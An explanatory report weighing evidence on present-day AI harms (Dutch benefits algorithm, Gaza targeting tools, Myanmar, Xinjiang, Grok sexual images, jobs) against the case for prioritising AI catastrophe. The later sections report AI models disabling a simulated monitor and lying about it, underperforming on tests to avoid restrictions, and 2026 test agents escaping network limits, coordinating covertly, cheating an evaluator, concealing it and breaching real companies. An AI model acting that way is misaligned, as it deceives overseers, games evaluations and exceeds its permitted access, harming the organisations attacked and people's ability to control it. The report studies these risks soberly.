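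Earlier protection would have been much cheaper. A ban on using nationality in the model would have removed the most obvious discrimination. A rule limiting repayment to the amount in dispute would have kept most of the debts small, whoever the authority investigated.

Empowerment would have helped by giving people proper access to the evidence. Parents and their lawyers, two journalists and a few members of parliament had to do most of the work of exposing the scandal without that access. When parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages.

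UNDP's special report describes a different arrangement in Estonia, where the constitution gives people the right to see the personal data the state holds on them. Estonian government databases also log every change to this data. A Dutch parent with similar rights could at least have found out earlier which information the authority was using.

The open-source remedy that UNDP favours in its 2025 note would probably have helped less. Publishing the code might have allowed researchers to spot the nationality indicator, but it would not have given a parent facing a demand for €20,000 the lawyer and the suspension of the debt that they needed.

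### What an error rate would have missed

Engineers usually judge a model of this kind by how often it is wrong. Suppose a family received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that it had paid €300 of its own contribution. A model that flagged the application as incorrect would be right under the rules, and any accuracy test would count the flag as a success, but the family would still have to repay the full €10,000. A more accurate model might therefore have ruined more families, because it would have found more small mistakes.

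An overall error rate also gives every mistake equal weight. A six-month wrongful investigation that a wealthy couple can withstand may leave a single parent without childcare, and then without a job. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Separate error rates for Dutch and foreign applicants would have helped show this, and AI ethics researchers routinely calculate such figures. But even those would have left out what happened to applicants after they were flagged, and the families in Eindhoven whom the anti-fraud team had singled out by other means.

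The number of recognised victims does not measure the harm done by the algorithm, because parents could qualify for compensation whether or not it had selected them. They qualified if officials had treated them with bias or if the rules had been too harsh. The parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament itself and the administrative courts, while Amnesty put more emphasis on the algorithm and its use of nationality.

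The evidence suggests that the model helped determine who came under suspicion, in a discriminatory way and on a large scale, while the size of the debts came from the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which judges upheld for years, and from the way officials collected the money. A system with the same rules but no model would still have ruined many of the families it investigated, though it might have investigated different ones. If the rules had been less harsh, the model would still have discriminated, but most families would have faced an unfair check and a modest bill.

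## How well documented are the present-day harms?

In the Dutch benefits scandal, official bodies eventually saw the files and could separate what the risk model did from what the rules and the officials did. Outsiders rarely get such access to an AI system. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI's effects on well-being published between 2010 and 2024. It classed 54% as conceptual, meaning they were based on reasoning without collecting data, and only 28% as quantitative. The conceptual share was 64% for studies of social cohesion, which includes surveillance and misinformation, and 86% for studies of existential risk.

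The human security argument rests on harm that is already happening, so it needs good evidence both that people suffered and that AI made a difference. In several of the best-known cases, the suffering is beyond serious doubt, but AI's role in it is uncertain.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military bombed Gaza with the help of several data tools. Human Rights Watch (2024), an international advocacy group, described three that bear on the choice of targets:

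- Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which they can mark someone as a target.
- The Gospel produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack.
- "Where's Daddy?" follows mobile phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, which according to press reports is often the family home.

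Lavender probably uses positive unlabeled learning, according to Human Rights Watch, which inferred this from an Israeli officer's presentation and had no access to the tool. The program starts with people the military already suspects and looks for the features they share in everyone else's data. Its score therefore measures resemblance to suspects, which is weaker than evidence of membership in an armed group. In a 2021 book about a system much like Lavender, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit listed repeated changes of phone or address as possible signs of membership, but civilians fleeing a war also change both.

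The gravest claims come from six unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published in April 2024. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, summarised them as saying that Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, listed up to 37,000 people at one point, and that the military knew it was only 90% accurate. The officers said they spent seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that it belonged to a man. If the 90% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

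Strikes on correctly identified targets could also kill many civilians. *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (Common Dreams, 2026) repeats New York Times findings that, from 7 October, mid-ranking officers could order strikes on any fighter, however junior, and risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. One AI-aided strike on a senior commander in the Jabalia refugee camp killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children.

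The Hamas-run health ministry counts more than 73,000 Palestinians killed in the war and does not separate civilians from fighters. The Israeli military thinks this total is largely accurate, and its officials estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter, according to *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (The Times of Israel, 2026). Nobody outside the military can say how many died in strikes that began with a suggestion from one of these tools, because Human Rights Watch could not document when, where or how extensively the military used them.

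The Israeli military denies that the tools select targets (IDF, 2024). It says Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and the Gospel suggests objects for an analyst to examine. By its account, the analyst must check the suggestion independently, a second officer must approve the target, and a commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The military repeated this on 1 October 2026 in a reply to *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff describe the bombing. As Ben Kimon reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (2026), the military also denied that its directives ever automatically permitted endangering a fixed number of civilians.

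The military's and the soldiers' accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the military acknowledges numerical thresholds for expected civilian harm but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. Both sides also agree that the tools existed and that people approved the strikes. The military mainly describes what its procedures require, while the soldiers describe what they say happened. The rule that an analyst must examine every suggestion does not show how long the analysts took.

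Sources disagree about how much AI added to the killing. David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against attributing too much to the software. If things were going wrong, he said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), the cause was people who had "the wrong rules". The limit of 20 civilians supports him, since it would have allowed very many deaths even if people had drawn up the target list by hand. But looser limits combined with faster target production mean a higher death toll, as one expert told the Washington Post in an article republished by NZ Herald. The military replied that the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees with the critics about speed but adds that outsiders cannot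 fully test the claims unless the military opens its systems.

Later inquiries have not filled this gap. A UN committee criticised AI-assisted targeting in November 2024, but the passages quoted in Informed Comment (2024) are qualified with "purportedly" and "reportedly". In June 2026 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israeli forces had deliberately targeted children, according to UN News's *Israel continues to commit genocide, atrocity crimes by deliberately targeting Palestinian children* (2026). That finding holds people responsible for deliberate acts and does not depend on any software. The Israeli military's first criminal investigations of the war concern troops who killed a five-year-old girl and her family, and 15 paramedics, according to Daily Sabah's *Israel opens first criminal probes into troops' Gaza killings*.

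There is also less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Yuval Abraham reported the Lavender story, co-directed the film *NAZA*, and is a main source for a legal paper by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak. In a television interview, the Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker doubted that anyone could have verified the film's claims. He said that in his own work he had several times been unable to confirm soldiers' testimony or had found it inaccurate. Abraham replied that Guardian editors had access to the raw material and that the film-makers had verified the cases.

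Some claims go beyond even these sources. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) treat the permitted number of civilian deaths as a minimum, and calculate that 100 targets would mean at least 1,500 deaths. The permitted number is a maximum, and many strikes would have killed fewer people. Inter Press Service's *AI Governance* opens with the line "Algorithms decide who lives and dies in Gaza", which is a stronger claim than anything Human Rights Watch could document.

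### Facebook and the 2017 violence in Myanmar

Facebook's ranking system chooses which posts each user sees, and in what order, by predicting what will make that person react, comment or share. Related programs recommend pages and groups. Critics argue that such ranking favours hateful posts because they provoke strong reactions.

In August 2017, after an armed group attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. An independent fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate. About 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. The mission interviewed hundreds of victims and witnesses and used satellite images, so the evidence of the violence itself is strong.

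The mission was more careful about Facebook. It noted that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, described it as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. But it did not measure how far the posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question.

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta, as the company is now called, had substantially contributed to the abuses. Amnesty drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. In some of these documents, Facebook researchers blamed recommendations and the pursuit of engagement for much of the spread of divisive content. But they were mostly describing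 the platform as a whole, and some wrote years after the 2017 abuses. Their findings make amplification in Myanmar likely, but they do not show how many people saw a given post because the ranking system had promoted it.

Facebook could have contributed in two other ways that involve little AI. The army ran a propaganda operation on the platform, and the New York Times reported that as many as 700 people worked on it. Facebook also employed few people who could read what users were posting. Reuters found that in early 2015 it had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problem posts, for a country with millions of users. A feed that showed the newest posts first would still have carried the army's propaganda, and Facebook would still have had few people who could read and remove it.

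Meta accepts part of the criticism. In 2018 it published an assessment it had commissioned from a consultancy, and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. It also removed the army commander's account. When Amnesty published its report, Meta replied that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had voluntarily given data to UN investigators. It has contested the refugees' legal claims for compensation.

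The history of the conflict is another reason for caution about attributing the violence to the ranking system. Violence in the same region in 2012 displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, when only a tiny share of Myanmar's population was online. The army had the motive and the means for its campaign without Facebook. Facebook may have changed how much public support the campaign found, but testing that would require records of how individual posts spread, which only Meta holds.

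### Predictive policing in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. SecurityWeek reported that the system collects information from facial-recognition cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, police checkpoints, banking records and home visits. It flags people it rates as potentially threatening, and officials investigate them.

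The evidence here is unusual because researchers examined part of the software. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform, with help from a security company in Berlin. The code contained forms for recording details such as a person's blood type and the colour of their car. It also listed 36 types of people for officials to look into, including people whose behaviour was lawful, such as those who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom socialised with their neighbours, or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

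The code also showed that much of the "prediction" was simple. Many of the rules were if-then statements. If the person driving a car was not its registered owner, for example, the app told an official to find out why. Some parts of the wider platform, such as facial recognition, use machine learning, but the app consists largely of a database, a list of suspicious acts and many officials filling in forms. Whether to call this AI is partly a matter of definition, and the people it flagged faced the same danger either way.

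Human Rights Watch says the government has subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang to heightened repression. Experts cited by the UN put the number held in camps at up to one million. Neither figure counts the people whom the platform flagged. A much narrower count of them comes from an official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019 with other leaked papers. In one week of June 2017, the platform named 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention, which together is about two in three of the people flagged that week.

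Few sources on any AI system connect its output to what happened next as this bulletin does, but it covers only one week and one area. Local officials were under heavy pressure to detain large numbers, and the bulletin cannot show how many of the same people the police would have detained without the platform. The software probably influenced who went to the camps more than whether there were camps.

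The Taipei Times (2019) reported that the Chinese government has said the surveillance is necessary to prevent terrorism and help the region's economy. The government described the camps as vocational training centres, and its embassy in London called the leaked papers fabrications. Several experts judged the papers authentic, and Human Rights Watch had already reached similar conclusions about the platform from the app's code. Human Rights Watch later corrected one detail, its link between the app and a Chinese facial-recognition company, after accepting that the company's code in the app did not work.

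### AI-generated sexual images of real people

Image generators can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic sexual picture. For years this took skill or a specialised "nudify" site. At the end of 2025 it became much easier on the social network X. Users could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to put her in a bikini or something more revealing, and Grok then posted the result publicly.

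Two organisations estimated the scale:

| Source | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 11 days from 29 December 2025 | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| New York Times | 9 days | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted by scaling up from a random sample of 20,000 out of about 4.6 million images. Its definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear. The group did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real women from images of invented people, or images made without consent from the rest. Its total is therefore an upper estimate of the number of abusive images of real people. The group also has a history with X, which sued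 it in 2023 and lost in the lower court. But the New York Times, using its own method, reached a figure of the same order.

Nobody seriously disputes that Grok produced sexualised images. Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "literally zero". His statement is compatible with the estimate for children, which also covers sexualised images without nudity. He also said users who made illegal content would face the consequences. X restricted the feature within weeks, after regulators in several countries opened inquiries.

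Surveys are a better guide than image counts to how many people are depicted. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, reported in 2025 that one in eight American teenagers knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude, and about one in 17 said it had happened to them. In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, published a study of 11 countries carried out with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT. At least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, one child in 25 said this had happened to them.

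These figures depend on what children know and are willing to tell. They may be too low because a girl may never learn that a classmate has made such a picture, or too high because some children may count crude edits made without AI. The link to AI is still much clearer than in the other cases, because the AI system itself produces the harmful picture. People could fake nude photographs long before AI, but no group of human editors could have made anything like 190 a minute, the rate implied by the estimate of 3 million.

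### Work

Unlike the other cases, employment has good data, and the harm is comparatively mild. The best-known study uses payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with, and compares their employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

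By June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of jobs that AI destroyed. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy. Companies seem mainly to be hiring fewer beginners, with little effect on base pay so far.

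Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and say they cannot establish how much AI caused. Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home, and beginners are harder to train remotely, so an employer with remote staff might prefer experienced people whether or not it uses AI.

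The gap remains after controlling for exposure to remote work and to rising interest rates, and after excluding technology companies and computer occupations. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. Remote work alone would not obviously produce that difference.

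Other results make the answer less certain. Controlling for education shrinks the gap, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, notes that researchers elsewhere have found less hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Those researchers date the start to 2022, however, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that year.

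Wu's analysis of September 2026 found no spike in graduate unemployment. This conflicts with the payroll data less than it seems to. The unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it excludes graduates who wanted to be programmers but work in shops, and those who stay at university because nobody is hiring. The payroll data on 22 to 25-year-olds also include people without degrees. But Wu's result does limit how serious the harm can be so far. If AI had left large numbers of graduates unable to find any job, the unemployment rate should have risen sharply. In human security terms, the evidence points to a weaker start in working life for some young people, which is a real loss of economic security but falls far short of destitution.

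### Where did AI make the difference?

Ranked by the strength of the evidence that AI itself made the difference, the five cases come out in this order:

1. **Sexual images.** The system makes the harmful object, and production on this scale would be impossible without it. The number of victims is uncertain.
2. **Xinjiang.** Researchers have read the app's code, and a leaked bulletin connects the platform's lists to detentions. The case would drop lower on a strict definition of AI that excluded simple rules.
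3. **Gaza.** The military confirms that it used the tools, and there is a plausible way for them to have increased the number of strikes. Their share of the deaths is unknown, and most of the detailed testimony is anonymous.
4. **Work.** The data are the best of the five, and the authors have tested the main rival explanations, but the effect of AI remains an inference from which jobs declined.
5. **Myanmar.** The evidence that people used Facebook to spread hatred is strong. Evidence about the ranking system's own effect in Myanmar is almost entirely indirect.

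Gaza and work could reasonably swap places in this ranking, depending on whether one gives more weight to insiders' accounts of how a system operated or to statistics that anyone can check against other surveys. The ranking also has little to do with how grave the harms are. The violence in Myanmar was among the worst atrocities of the decade, and it comes last only because armed people with a plan were enough on their own to cause it.

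### Why incident counts do not measure frequency

Advocates often cite totals from incident databases as evidence of present-day harm. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects press reports and other documents about events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford's *AI Index*, an annual survey of the field, used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. This increase does not establish that harm from AI rose by half in a year.

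Incidents in the database have no fixed size. It includes Human Rights Watch's report on the Xinjiang app, which concerns a system that watches millions of people, and entries about a single faulty chatbot answer, and each adds one to a total. Editors also have to decide whether three million images from one chatbot are one incident or many.

An event also enters the database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved, and publishes an account that a volunteer or editor finds. Journalists write more about famous companies, and an English-language database will miss much of what happens outside English-speaking countries. Many victims never find out that software selected them. Dutch parents learned about the risk model only years after the tax authority had stopped their payments. A rise in the count may therefore mean more harm, more use of AI or more reporters assigned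 to the subject.

Reports to authorities have the same weakness. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States, recorded more than a million reports of child abuse material linked to AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Bloomberg found that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had checked data collected to train its models and found abuse images already in circulation. Most of the increase came from one company checking more thoroughly, and the images it found were not made by AI.

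A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of children in a country or the number of decisions a system made. The UNICEF study could estimate a rate because its researchers surveyed a sample of children, including those who had not been harmed. Databases are useful in other ways, since one documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can occur, and a collection of similar cases can help engineers and regulators find a common cause.

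## What is the case for putting AI catastrophe first?

People who put AI catastrophe first cannot point to its victims, because it has not happened. They rely on an argument with four premises:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast.
2. Some of these capabilities could cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of the AI.
3. Some of that harm could be irreversible.
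4. Nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster afterwards, so prevention has to come before the event.

The evidence for rising capabilities is strong. The evidence that they could cause mass harm is mixed, and the claim about irreversible harm rests almost entirely on theory. Even if all four premises are true, they establish only that prevention must start early. Ranking it above work on present-day harms requires a further argument, usually that a small chance of losing the whole future outweighs smaller, certain losses in expected value.

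### Who makes the argument

Heads of leading AI companies and many researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023). The statement makes a weaker claim than "catastrophe first", since it does not compare extinction risk with present-day harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, also describes preventing catastrophe as a goal to pursue alongside work on current harms, and notes that people disagree about the balance.

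Supporters differ over how a catastrophe would come about. Grey and Segerie sort the possible causes into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by building a biological weapon. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Systemic risks arise as AI spreads through society and people come to depend on it or power becomes concentrated. They overlap with what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risk.

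People who warn of AI catastrophe also differ in how sure they are. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about AI far smarter than humans. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he says that building such a system with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads two international assessments of AI risk, takes the danger seriously, but neither assessment gives a probability for it.

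### Are capabilities rising fast?

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

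The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a review by more than 100 experts, estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2024. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 89 days, though METR later cut some recent values by up to 20%. Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months.

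A model that succeeds half the time is still unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. An index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests shows a steadier climb, with the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, roughly fits that trend. Past growth is well established, but Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

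### Could misuse cause mass harm?

Biological weapons are the usual example of how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, because a pathogen can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. But someone making a weapon also has to carry out the procedures, and until 2026 there was little evidence on whether AI helps people do that.

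Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters switched off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

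The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest lead was in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%, but even that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned pooled analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

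So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, but its result is evidence against a very large one. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it doesn't measure how much newer models help or how much AI helps trained biologists. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to exist.

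Results from other studies are mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which AI substantially helped with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon, and several earlier ones that found little or no effect. Hong and colleagues note that most public studies tested planning and looking things up, which are easier for a chatbot to help with than laboratory work. Researchers also cannot run the most direct test, because weapons treaties and national security laws limit what they may study.

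Evidence of capability is stronger for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They add that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in May 2026 that models were improving on its own cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. However, it is harder to see how a cyberattack would kill as many people as a pandemic. It would have to disable power, water or hospitals over a wide area for a long time. Bengio and colleagues also say it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

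AI developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and report when a model approaches or crosses one. The table's 2025 entries come from Bengio and colleagues, and its 2026 entries from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

| Developer and model | Year | Danger | What the developer concluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent | 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | Treated both as "High" capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence |
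| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | The model triggered an early warning |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons |
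| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Cyberattacks | The first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the level above "High" |

"Could not rule out" describes a lack of evidence, so the 2025 entries are weak support for the claim that AI can cause mass harm. OpenAI's finding that Astra reached the level is firmer, but the company wrote the threshold and judged the result itself.

### Could people lose control?

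Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They say this requires a system that is capable of undermining control, tends to use that capability, and is deployed where it has the opportunity.

Those who put AI catastrophe first point to early signs of the relevant capabilities in laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Leading models can also often recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. However, the settings were artificial, and an instruction to succeed at all costs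 invites extreme behaviour.

An AI can develop an unwanted tendency by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that place, which during training looked the same as learning to collect the coin.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, but are improving in relevant areas. A year earlier, the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had found only "modest advancement" towards those capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that edition's finding of a "broad consensus" that AI could not yet pose the risk. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI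 will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and part of its case is now out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress, but a few months later METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The report also predates the incidents in which AI agents under test broke into real organisations.

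### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. The UN General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reviewed the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The paper describes how, from May to July, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated across test runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test scored them.

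Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

One explanation is poor security. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) treats this as the default interpretation and says basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The agents were also being tested on hacking, so their ability to hack is unsurprising.

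The more serious explanation concerns the agents' goals. As quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel distinguishes ordinary errors from misalignment. Greater competence makes an error-prone system safer, but it may make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous, because the system gets better at reaching that goal. The agents worked together to cheat on the evaluation, a goal the developers had not assigned. Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

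The two explanations are compatible, since the agents could have tried to get out in pursuit of a better score and succeeded because their isolation was weak. The attack took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. OpenAI then contained them. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it says that stopping this incident is no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents.

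The UK AI Security Institute has since found similar behaviour in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off for these tests, so the figures do not describe the product customers use.

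### From unauthorised action to extinction

Unauthorised action by AI agents and advanced cyber capability are now observed facts, but extinction is an inference from them. To get from one to the other, several more things would have to happen:

1. An AI system would have to keep operating while people tried to shut it down. OpenAI managed to contain its agents, and the models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers.
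2. The system would have to gain enough computing power, money or human help to resist for a long time. None of the 2026 incidents came close to this.
3. Its actions would have to kill people on a global scale, or take over the institutions they depend on.
4. No group of survivors could ever recover or regain control.

Misuse could skip the first two steps, since a person who releases an engineered pathogen does not need an AI that resists shutdown. But the harm would still have to be global and permanent, which even a very deadly pandemic might not be.

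Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complained that writers mostly describe extinction from AI vaguely, without a step-by-step account of how current systems could cause it. Researchers have since tried to collect such accounts. According to a Russian-language article, RBC-Ukraine's *95 сценариев катастрофы из-за ИИ*, they checked 3,184 documents and found 58 that set out at least one complete path to extinction, permanent collapse or a locked-in dystopia. Those 58 documents contained 95 scenarios, but the researchers warned that this number does not indicate how likely any of them is.

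The argument for early prevention is strongest for existential catastrophe, where there is also the least evidence. Grey and Segerie point out that people can't learn from a failure if it is an existential catastrophe. But they can learn from smaller failures that come first, as aviation and medicine have done, provided that these failures are similar enough to the catastrophe and happen early enough. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people unprotected.

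### What do experts forecast?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control AI, and 5% in two other versions. Scher described the result more starkly to TVW, saying that the median researcher surveyed sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Because the question also covered disempowerment, a respondent could give 10% while expecting most people to survive.

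Some estimates of the risk come from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well. Other estimates come from individuals.

| Who | Estimate | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment |
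| Ord, in *The precipice* | 10% | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI within a century |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Median 3% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Median 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| A safety researcher leaving Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* | More than 10% | AI killing all humans within ten years |

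Even the median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight, and the departing researcher expects a larger risk in a much shorter time. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an AI takeover, and told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI".

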